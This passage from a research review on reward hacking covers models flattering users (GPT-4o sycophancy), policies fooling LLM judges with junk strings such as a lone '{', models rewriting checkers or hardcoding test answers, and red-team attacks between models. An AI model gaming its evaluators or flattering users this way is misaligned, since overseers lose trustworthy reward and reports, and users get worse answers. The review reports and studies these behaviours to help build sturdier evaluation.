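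During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% to 42.5%, by weight, of the criteria that reward including particular content, but it met slightly fewer of those that check for errors and unwanted content. The average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Among responses to the same question, those that met more of the criteria for included content tended to make more claims and more false ones, but the share of claims that were false was similar. Much of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from making more claims rather than from a higher error rate per claim.

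This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not train a policy on rubrics with different weights. The comparison also depends on the instructions given to the judges without rubrics, which were to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short, accurate response to a longer one that listed many items and got several wrong. No people compared the two policies' responses. Still, all three models reached the same conclusion, and many readers would dislike responses nearly three times as long.

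A stronger judge helped here too. The drop in overall quality was less than half as large with the strong judge as with the weak one in medicine, and about a fifth as large in science. But even in science, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons without rubrics.

An outside benchmark can miss this problem if it has the same gap as the training rubrics. The policy trained with the strong judge scored much higher on HealthBench than the untrained policy, but judges without rubrics rated its responses to the same questions slightly lower overall (4.41 versus 4.64). HealthBench gives more weight to avoiding faults than the training rubrics do, but over three-quarters of its weight still rewards responses for including something.

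### GPT-4o and users' approval

OpenAI met a similar problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's model, GPT-4o, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

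OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that several changes in the update, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favor agreeable answers, which probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the episode does not show how much the ratings contributed.

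The GPT-4o case is closer to an incomplete rubric than to a judge's mistake. A thumbs-up may accurately record that someone liked a response, but people can like a response that is bad for them. GPT-4o moved toward a kind of answer that many people reward, and there is no sign that it found a strange input that fooled an evaluator, as the Go adversaries did.

OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as its training signal. In a small user trial, the model did well on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and preferences between responses. It also did well on automated tests of behavior, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users had liked it.

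Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block future releases over problems with a model's behavior, even when user trials looked good, but it did not promise to stop using thumbs-up data.

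## How large are an evaluator's exploit regions, and which does training find first?

Some judges accept responses that contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was discovered when a training run collapsed. The run trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions, with four responses to each, and used a 72-billion-parameter judge to compare every response with a reference answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained policy's responses consisted only of the words "Thought process:", and the judge accepted about 90% of all the policy's responses.

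Testing a judge on its own can reveal many flaws of this kind, but predicting which one a policy will learn to exploit also requires knowing what the policy tends to write.

### Judges that accept empty answers

After the collapse, Zhao and colleagues tested 12 judges, including two of their own, with ten empty responses. Some were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. The table shows the average acceptance rate for some of the judges across the ten responses and five sets of questions, and the highest rate for any single response on any set.

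| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned to grade | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response they are supposed to grade. One result supports this: removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate on grade-school arithmetic problems from 88% to zero. But on a set of general reasoning questions, the rate only fell from 62% to 50%.

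Letting the judge reason before its verdict and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the exploits' average success rate from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5-7B. The smaller judge is a counterexample to what the Go attacks suggested, that more computation per judgment would make exploits succeed less often.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 judges on 471 mathematics problems with 13 types of junk answer, including stray symbols, random characters, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, instructions to the grader and fake system messages. Average false-positive rates ranged from 0.1% to 24%. The most vulnerable judge, a small model specialized in mathematics, accepted 78% of answers that claimed to be correct and gave an empty justification.

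In these tests Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of junk answers, compared with 67% in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The prompts probably account for much of the difference. Huang and colleagues left the question out of their standard prompt for judges without special training, and told those judges to reject nonsense.

How often an evaluator accepts a junk answer also depends on the answer's exact text. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8% of answers made of stray symbols. Lyu and colleagues, using the same prompt, found that it accepted a lone "{" on 69% of problems. An average over one type of junk answer can therefore hide a string that works far more often, and a policy needs only one such string to exploit the evaluator.

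Judges that compare two responses have had similar weaknesses. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant response to every instruction. It had a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the benchmark's correction for length. People designed that response to cheat, so the result shows that the exploit existed, but not that ordinary training would have found it.

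### Searching for flaws directly

Lists of known junk answers reveal only part of an exploit region. A complete search is possible for very short responses. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) ranked every possible one-token response to a prompt under ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The number of possible responses grows too quickly with length to search longer ones this way. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token responses and 10²⁵ five-token responses.

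Optimization can search longer sequences without trying them all. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) looked for tokens that would raise the scores of process reward models, which grade each step of a solution. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, 100 optimized tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95 on one set of contest problems and from 0.31 to 0.92 on problems from another year's contest. Many of the tokens were ordinary connecting words such as "Therefore".

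The scores stayed high after small changes to these tokens, so the exploit was a broad region rather than an isolated point. But the same attack lowered another model's average score from 0.66 to 0.44, probably because each solution received the score of its worst step, and tokens that raised one step's score lowered another's.

A policy may never write the strings that such searches find. According to *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), gradient-based attacks on judges tend to produce strings with a perplexity of a million or more. A language model gives each token in such a string a probability of about one in a million, so even a five-token string would appear about once in 10³⁰ samples.

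*AdvJudge-Zero* instead searches for sequences of one to seven tokens to which the judge assigns high probability where the answer goes. It needs no examples of known flaws. In tests on six open judges and several datasets, it found sets of sequences with false-positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, compared with 54–72% for ten strings chosen by people. These judges therefore had large exploit regions even among fairly natural text. However, the search used the judge's predictions, so it did not measure how often a separate policy would write the same sequences.

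### How newer judges do

Lyu and colleagues tested two judges released in 2026 with one fixed example of each of 14 types of junk answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone "{" on 85% of problems, a phrase that introduces a solution on 3%, and a fake system message on 0.6%. It hardly ever accepted any of the others. Qwen3.8-27B accepted the introductory phrase on 1.5% of problems and a one-word answer on 0.4%, and it never accepted the other 12.

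So the newer of the two was much harder to fool with known tricks, but the test did not include a search for new ones. Some older judges trained for grading do equally well. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 graded answers and 20,000 opening sentences of solutions, each labeled as wrong. On average, it accepted 0.1% of their empty responses as correct.

Fluent mistakes like those Wang's judges accepted are also much harder to catch than junk, and the tests with junk answers do not measure how well judges catch them.

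### A vulnerable judge that training did not exploit

Huang and colleagues trained a policy with 7 billion parameters against two versions of a small judge. One was an ordinary reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the other was a copy that they had fine-tuned to grade more accurately. In each run, fixed rules graded every answer first, and the judge then regraded the answers that the rules had rejected.

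The policy exploited only the fine-tuned version. After about 450 training steps, this judge's reward surged while ratings from GPT-4o, the gold reward, began to diverge and later fell steeply. The policy was writing single symbols or long strings of random characters. It also exploited the same judge after about 400 steps on a second set of mathematics problems and about 200 steps on science questions.

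The tests on junk answers would not have clearly predicted this. The original judge accepted 24% of stray symbols and 21% of random strings, while the fine-tuned version accepted 30% and 11%. Huang and colleagues suggested that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the original judge.

Lyu and colleagues tested specific strings and found a simpler explanation, which is that the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on only 13%. They then trained policies that initially behaved the same way against each judge. On hard problems, the policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned judge was still more accurate on ordinary answers, at 98% compared with 93%.

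### Predicting the first flaw

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure, a flaw's propensity times its false-positive rate, predicts which flaw a policy will exploit first.

Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per training step. If 1% of them contain a flaw that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the flaw is rewarded about 1.5 times per step (256 × 0.01 × 0.60). If another 4% contain a second flaw that the judge accepts 30% of the time, that flaw is rewarded about 3.1 times per step (256 × 0.04 × 0.30). If the policy first exploits whichever flaw is rewarded more often, it should exploit the second one first, even though the judge accepts the first at twice the rate.

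To test this, the researchers planted each type of junk answer at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning data for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. They rotated the rates to create three starting policies, so that each type appeared once at each rate. The policies' propensities to produce each type therefore differed, while a judge's false-positive rates stayed the same.

The study had 36 main runs. The researchers used four judges in six runs each, one for each combination of starting policy and problem difficulty (hard or easy). They used another three judges, held out to test whether the results would carry over, in three runs each on hard problems. The last three runs were controls with no junk in the fine-tuning data. Before training, the researchers measured each flaw's propensity from 4,000 sampled responses and recorded its exposure.

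Exploitation took hold in 12 runs. In all 12, the first flaw to take hold had the highest exposure, which is the product of propensity and false-positive rate. It also had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither.

Exposure had a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in predicting which flaws a policy would exploit at all. In the runs with the four original judges, exposure ranked an exploited flaw above an unexploited one 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the false-positive rate and 85% for propensity. Exploitation was no less common with judges that were more accurate on ordinary answers and, if anything, was more common.

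Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. The starting step was roughly 280 divided by the exposure, so a flaw that earned 3.1 rewards per step would take hold around step 90. No flaw with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs, and several above that level also failed to, usually because another flaw took over first.

### Two flaws at a time

In the main runs, junk made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than most real datasets would contain, so the six later runs with only two planted types are a more realistic test. In each pair, the policy wrote one flaw more often and the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows each flaw's propensity, false-positive rate and exposure (in rewards per step) for the first of each pair's two runs.

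| Judge | Flaw exploited first | Other planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | False claim of expert analysis: 2.1% × 61%, exposure 3.3 | Empty claim of proof: 0.6% × 90%, exposure 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone symbol: 2.5% × 69%, exposure 4.3 | Introductory phrase: 0.7% × 86%, exposure 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty claim of proof: 1.4% × 90%, exposure 3.2 | Fake system message: 1.9% × 30%, exposure 1.4 |

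In all six runs, the policy learned to exploit the higher-exposure flaw first. The false-positive rate alone would have predicted the wrong flaw in the first two pairs, as would propensity alone in the third. The researchers recorded their predictions before training.

The researchers deliberately chose fairly clear cases. They required the leading flaw to have at least 1.3 times the exposure of the runner-up, and they dropped another pair because its predicted order wasn't stable enough. The results show that both factors matter, but not how well exposure separates nearly tied flaws.

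### Blocking a flaw, and later takeovers

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four of the main runs with a rule that blocked one flaw, as a developer might do after discovering it. In two of these runs, they blocked the flaw that the judge accepted most often, which had not been the first one exploited, and the policy still exploited the same flaw first as before. In the other two, they blocked the flaw that had been exploited first, and another took hold just 10 or 20 steps later than the original had. Similarly, when KataGo's defenders trained it against one form of the cyclic attack, another form soon worked.

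Exposure correctly predicted the first flaw in three of these four runs, and the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the fourth run, exposure predicted a fake system message, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so writing this message gave the policy almost no advantage.

Sometimes a second flaw took hold after the first. In three of the four runs with the first two pairs of flaws, the other planted flaw took hold 10 to 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300. Similar shifts occurred in two main runs and one of the runs with a blocked flaw. In every case, the judge accepted the later flaw more often than the earlier one.

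This follows from how GRPO works, since it reinforces only types of response that the judge accepts more often than average. At the start of training on hard problems, the judges accepted about 21% of responses, so many exploits could become more common, and the one that earned rewards fastest spread fastest. Once most responses were a lone symbol that the judge accepted 69% of the time, the average approached 69%. An introductory phrase accepted 86% of the time could still become more common, but an exploit accepted 60% of the time would now become rarer.

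For the second flaw to take over later, the policy must also keep producing it. In one run, the policy had already stopped producing the flaw that the judge accepted more often, and the first flaw remained dominant.

### Why hard problems matter

The judges accepted junk 14.7% of the time on both hard and easy problems, but the policies learned to exploit them only on the hard ones, because each mistaken reward was worth more there.

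Early in training, the judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. For groups of eight, the advantage formula gives an accepted response an advantage of 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. Each accepted junk answer therefore had about 2.6 times as much weight in the policy update if the problem was hard. Some versions of GRPO do not divide by the standard deviation, but an accepted response would still have about twice as much weight on hard problems.

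This also exposes a weakness in the simple exposure score, which ignores how often the judge accepts everything else. A better score multiplies propensity by the flaw's average advantage:

propensity × (f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

where f is the flaw's false-positive rate and q is the share of all responses that the judge accepts. Take the two flaws from the earlier example, one with a propensity of 1% and a false-positive rate of 60%, and the other with 4% and 30%. If the judge accepts 20% of all responses, both flaws score exactly 0.01, even though the second has twice the exposure. If it accepts less than 20%, the second flaw leads, and if it accepts more, the first one does.

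In the runs with the four original judges, this score ranked an exploited flaw above an unexploited one 99% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure. Most of the improvement came from easy problems, where flaws with high exposure were never exploited. Both scores identified the first flaw exploited in all 12 main runs with exploitation and all six runs with two flaws.

The correction matters even more for ordinary mistakes. In Wang's experiment, about a tenth of the larger policy's outputs were wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a batch of 256 responses, that would be about 26 mistaken rewards per step, far more than any junk answer earned at the start of Lyu and colleagues' two-flaw runs. But the judge accepted only 22% of wrong answers, compared with 66% of all answers, so wrong answers had a negative advantage on average. Training could favor only the kinds of mistakes that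 the judge accepted more than 66% of the time.

### No exploitation without planted flaws

All the exploitation that Lyu and colleagues recorded in their main runs depended on junk answers planted in the policy's fine-tuning data. In three control runs without the planted junk, they trained on hard problems against the most vulnerable of their four original judges, and no exploitation took hold in 300 steps. It took hold in all three matching runs with the junk.

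The policy failed to exploit the judge even though it could learn some exploits that quickly. When the researchers built an artificial judge that accepted every answer not written in the required box, exploitation began at step 150. Answers without a box are a much broader target than the 14 kinds of junk.

The control runs show that a severe flaw can remain unused throughout a normal but short training run. However, the policies of Zhao and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues exploited junk answers without anyone planting them first. Unlike the policies in the control runs, those policies had 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion and had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

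Huang and colleagues also sampled far more responses. At 8,192 per step, their policy had written about 3.7 million by step 450, compared with 76,800 in a full run by Lyu and colleagues. But the difference in sampling does not explain the collapse that Zhao and colleagues reported, which took at most 120,000 responses. The phrase that took over in their run is a common way to begin a real solution, so the policy may have needed only to stop after the opening, a much smaller change than learning to answer with a bracket.

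### Where a policy's starting habits come from

A policy can acquire bad habits from its training data without anyone planting them. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this with a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one program file, and a second file checks it. Because the model can edit both files, it can earn the reward by changing the target or rewriting the check.

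Of eight models, only two learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, and kept those that passed the check. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. After fine-tuning on this data, several models that had not learned to cheat before did so during reinforcement learning. One cheated on 96% of problems in the final test. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, the same model's cheating rate stayed near zero.

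In another test, they kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. Three smaller models began cheating later with 5% than with the higher shares. But starting habits did not fully determine whether a model cheated, since Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters hardly cheated even after fine-tuning with the original 1.2% share of cheats.

The examples also influenced how models cheated. One fine-tuned model almost always rewrote the check, while a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number. The checker was a program, but the same could happen with a learned evaluator. If developers use a flawed evaluator to select fine-tuning data, they may teach the policy to produce answers that exploit the evaluator's flaws.

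CATCH, another 2026 study of programming tasks with deliberate loopholes, also found that a policy's initial tendency to exploit loopholes and the difficulty of earning reward affect when exploitation emerges, according to Lyu and colleagues' summary.

How often a behavior appears at the start of training can be a misleading guide to which behavior training will favor. In one set of programming tasks from Deng and colleagues, a policy could earn full reward by passing a few visible tests. At first, many of the programs that passed were genuine but incorrect attempts at the task, and far fewer just listed the expected outputs, but programs that listed the outputs eventually dominated training.

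One plausible reason is that a trick spreads to other problems more easily than a mistake does. The junk answers that Lyu and colleagues planted were nearly all fixed strings that worked across many problems, so a reward on one problem encouraged the same answer on the next. An honest mistake is often specific to its problem. Exposure therefore probably works best for comparing flaws that are equally easy to reuse.

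Deng and colleagues built a simulator that accounts for this spread. For each problem, it tracks the probability of a correct answer, an exploit or some other failure, and it learns how a reward on one problem changes behavior on others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter policy, then predicted when exploits would make up half the outputs of 4-billion-parameter policies. Its predictions of the typical onset were off by 11%, while estimates based on five real runs of the same setup were off by 24%. They also used the simulator to choose problem orderings that delayed exploitation by an average of 97% compared with four standard orderings.

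### Longer runs, larger policies and active search

Extrapolating from 300 steps to a long training run is difficult. If Lyu and colleagues' original policy kept writing junk answers at its starting rate, it would need more than 8,000 steps to collect enough rewards.

That estimate could be much too late, because rewards compound. If a flaw's share of the outputs doubled every 10 steps, one that started 100 times rarer would reach the same level only about 66 steps later. In the main runs, the winning flaws had earned rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial rate by the time they took hold. In the six runs with two flaws, the figure was 2.1 to 3.4 times, and exploitation began about a third sooner than predicted.

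But compounding can begin only after the policy samples the flaw, and a rare flaw may disappear before it has been rewarded enough. Lyu and colleagues tried a timing formula based on compounding, but it matched the observed order of onset slightly less well than exposure did. The flaws their policies learned to exploit were all fairly common at the start, so the experiments can't establish which rule holds for very rare ones.

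A larger policy might write fewer junk answers, or it might produce kinds of flaws missing from the list of 14, which the detectors in this study would not have recognized as junk. A policy that explored more, by deliberately trying unusual answers, could also reach flaws that ordinary sampling would almost never produce.

The Go adversaries had that kind of help from a curriculum and tree search, which let them find the cyclic attack even though they did not play it at the start of training. They also used far more computing power. The cyclic adversary trained for 2,223 GPU-days, while Lyu and colleagues' main runs averaged 4.8 hours on a single, newer GPU.

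## Must a policy be more capable than its judge to exploit it?

The Go adversaries beat KataGo even though they lose to amateurs. If a language model can likewise exploit a judge more capable than itself, developers cannot protect a training run just by choosing a judge at least as capable as the policy.

There are two rival accounts of what makes exploitation likely. According to the capability-gap account, exploitation becomes more likely as the policy becomes more capable relative to its judge, because a policy that knows more than its judge can make mistakes the judge cannot detect. If this is correct, a judge at least as capable as the policy should be fairly safe. According to the judge-error account, the risk depends on the judge's mistakes, so even a weak policy could exploit a strong judge by producing more of the wrong answers that the judge already accepts.

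Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) give the capability-gap account in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, writing that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve 67% of the test problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it, but its accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell while its reward kept rising. The same model reached 77% when trained with a reward based on the correct answer instead of the judge.

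The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, and the policy exploited it sooner. But both accounts predict this result, because weakening a judge widens the gap between it and the policy and also makes it err more often. Telling the accounts apart requires varying the policy and the judge separately.

### Similar gaps, different judges

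To test this, Wang trained two policies against eight frozen judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four runs of each. The policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and could solve 33% and 61% of held-out arithmetic problems, respectively, before reinforcement learning.

For each combination, Wang set the judge's threshold for acceptance so that it initially accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers. Exploitation then shows up as a rise in F, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. If F₀ is that share before training, the fooled fraction is

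(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

A judge that accepts 27% of wrong answers at first and 86% later has a fooled fraction of (0.86 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.81. Wang counted exploitation as starting at the first step where this fraction reached 0.3 and stayed there for two consecutive five-step windows. The table shows the typical onset for each combination and the share of wrong answers the judge accepted before training and during steps 101 to 150.

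| Judge | 0.5B policy: wrong answers accepted | Onset (step) | 1.5B policy: wrong answers accepted | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | Not run | | 55% → 99% | 18 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 43% → 99% | 13 | Not run | |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% → 99% | 14 | 56% → 98% | 17 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% → 86% | 17 | 36% → 78% | 23 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 45% → 91% | 19 | 54% → 91% | 34 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% → 47% | 49 | 22% → 54% | 45 |
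| OLMo-2, 7B | 27% → 89% | 17 | Not run | |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28% → 76% | 23 | Not run | |

A policy could exploit a judge more capable than itself. The Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters could solve 60.5% of the held-out problems, nearly twice as many as the smaller policy, but it ended up accepting almost every wrong answer that policy wrote. The smaller policy also exploited judges about 15 times its size.

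To compare the two accounts, Wang needed a measure of the gap. Wang represented a judge's skill by its AUC, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The gap is then

logit(AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

A larger gap means that the judge is further ahead of the policy. For the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the AUC is 0.844 and the accuracy is 0.33, so the gap is 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. For the larger policy and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the gap is 1.49. The capability-gap account predicts that exploitation will start no earlier with the first pair than with the second, but it started at step 17 with the first and step 45 with the second. A second comparison, which Wang had also chosen in advance, also contradicted the account's prediction.

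Across all 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC had a lower fooled fraction late in training, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation between the gap and the fooled fraction was only −0.30, and its 95% interval included zero. This favors the judge-error account, but chance could explain the difference between the two correlations, because there are only 12 combinations and the two measures overlap heavily. The gap is the judge's AUC on a logit scale minus a constant for each policy.

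Only one judge, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, was smaller than its policy. It solved 58.5% of the problems, so it was about as capable as the policy. The policy exploited it about as quickly as it exploited the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, so there was no sign that a judge smaller than its policy was especially vulnerable. But the experiment did not test a judge much less capable than its policy, which is the case that most concerns Kenton and colleagues.

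A judge's overall accuracy does not determine how easily a policy exploits it either. On the larger policy's answers, the small Qwen3 judge and the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge had almost the same AUC, about 0.70, but exploitation began at step 18 with one and step 34 with the other. Lyu and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was both more accurate than the original and easier to exploit. The judge-error account is more plausible if it concerns the particular errors that a policy can learn to trigger rather than the judge's average error rate.

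### Larger policies against the same evaluator

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that both exploited the same evaluator about as quickly and as severely. They had expected the larger policy to exploit it more, as it should if the capability gap drives exploitation. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the difference between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same too. The larger policy gained less from training only because it started out better.

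Their main comparison used a reward model with 12 million parameters, far smaller than either policy. Results were similar with a reward model of 3 billion parameters, which was larger than one policy and smaller than the other. Whether the policy was larger than the reward model therefore made no obvious difference. One explanation they suggest is that this kind of training mostly reweights responses the starting policy already gives. A larger policy would then start with better responses but be no better at searching for the reward model's errors.

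Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, using policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. At every size, the panel of stronger judges initially rejected about 39% of the newly credited criteria, by weight, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. The panel still gave the larger policies higher rewards. By its measure, the largest policy was still improving when its run ended at step 400, while the others had peaked at steps 250 and 200. Greater capability seems to have helped the policy give better answers without making it exploit the judge more. With one run per size, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

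Wang's results for policy size are mixed. Under both judges with 3 billion parameters, exploitation began later for the larger policy. Under the 7-billion-parameter judge, the fooled fraction reached 0.3 at similar times for both policies, but it reached 0.5 much sooner for the larger one, at about step 90 instead of step 192. The fooled fraction usually leveled off just below 0.5, so small differences between runs can greatly change when it reaches that threshold.

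*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2025) varied the sizes of both the policy and the reward model over a wider range, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, when training models for creative writing. According to Wang's summary, the size of the reward model mattered most, even when the reward model was already far larger than the policy. This also fits the judge-error account better, because a reward model can keep making fewer mistakes as it grows, even after it is much larger than the policy.

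### Sudden changes in more capable agents

These comparisons cover a limited range of policies, and some exploits may appear only above a certain level of capability. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated settings with nine flawed reward functions. They made the agents' networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, depending on the setting. In five of the nine cases, larger networks led to a lower true reward, and in four of those the drop was abrupt.

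In one case, an agent controlled a car joining a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks let the car merge, which briefly slowed the traffic. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the people in the stopped car stuck. The results for smaller networks gave little warning of this change.

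Capability took other forms too. In a version of the traffic task, giving the agent finer control over its acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. In a simulated epidemic, an agent with a larger network imposed restrictions earlier than one with a smaller network. The proxy rewarded the low hospital use and low average level of restrictions that resulted, but did not count the political harm of acting before people could see a threat.

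These rewards were fixed formulas, not learned judges. An agent earned a high score by pursuing the wrong goal well, much as a policy can satisfy an incomplete rubric without deceiving the judge. Getting better at the task directly helped the agent exploit the reward, though fooling a judge with a wrong answer may require no skill at the task. Still, the abrupt changes are a reason not to extrapolate from small policies, and Wang acknowledges that results from two policy sizes cannot rule out a threshold.

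Greater capability can also reduce exploitation, because it gives a policy more ways to earn the reward by doing the task as intended. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combined those features. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller, though it never disappeared.

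Part of that difference probably reflects limited skill rather than exploitation, since a weak model may try to make the features work together and fail. But some agents clearly exploited the tests. One wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. The evaluators were again programs, so the result shows how capability can help a policy earn its score honestly, but not how capability affects the search for a judge's errors.

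### Learning from reward and attacking by prompting

The best evidence that a capability gap matters comes from a different kind of attack, in which one language model tries to talk another into breaking its safety rules. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. Attackers with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, succeeded more often. Success rates fell sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's.

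Four early Llama models were exceptions. They resisted attacks much better than expected from their capability, which the researchers take as a sign that heavy safety training can protect a model against stronger attackers.

Training against a judge differs from these attacks in how the attacker learns. In Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, an attacker had up to 25 attempts at each request. Its weights were fixed, so it had to think of an approach and improve it using only the earlier attempts and feedback in its prompt. In reinforcement learning, each success changes the weights, so the policy does not need to understand why a response worked.

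The number of attempts also makes a large difference. Suppose a certain kind of response fools the target once in 1,000 tries. An attacker with 25 attempts has about a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once. Each of Wang's policies wrote 9,600 answers in 150 training steps, enough for about ten successes if every answer were of that kind. Each success could make the next one more likely.

The targets' errors also differ. Developers train a language model to refuse the kinds of requests that these attackers make, so an attacker needs to find an unusual failure, whereas a judge makes many of its mistakes in ordinary grading. Wang's judges accepted between 16% and 56% of the policies' wrong answers before any training.

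Attacking by prompting, however, has the advantage that a capable attacker can reason its way to an idea it would almost never produce by chance, whereas reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy happens to sample. If a policy reasons about its judge before it answers, capability could matter more, because the policy might deliberately try something that random sampling would miss. The experiments with small policies provide little evidence about this possibility.

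### Judges that reason before scoring

KataGo was harder to beat when it searched more positions before each move, but search never made it unbeatable. The closest counterpart in a language-model judge is reasoning before it gives a score. Kenton and colleagues' results with a weakened judge suggest that reasoning helps, but the researchers also shortened the judge's replies when they turned off its reasoning.

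Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied such judges in more detail in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold reward came from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, which rated responses to general instructions from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to predict those ratings, some directly and some after reasoning. They trained most of the reasoning judges first to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then to predict its ratings through reinforcement learning. They then trained policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against each judge for up to 1,200 steps.

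The table shows how well some of the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b before they graded any policy in training, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The last column shows how the policies' gold reward changed.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold reward during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
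| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation first | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation first | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of responses was a poor predictor of how much gold reward policies trained against that judge would get. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less often than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, but policies trained against the reasoning judge got far more gold reward. Among judges without reasoning, larger ones led to a higher peak in gold reward and a later fall, but gold reward eventually fell with all of them.

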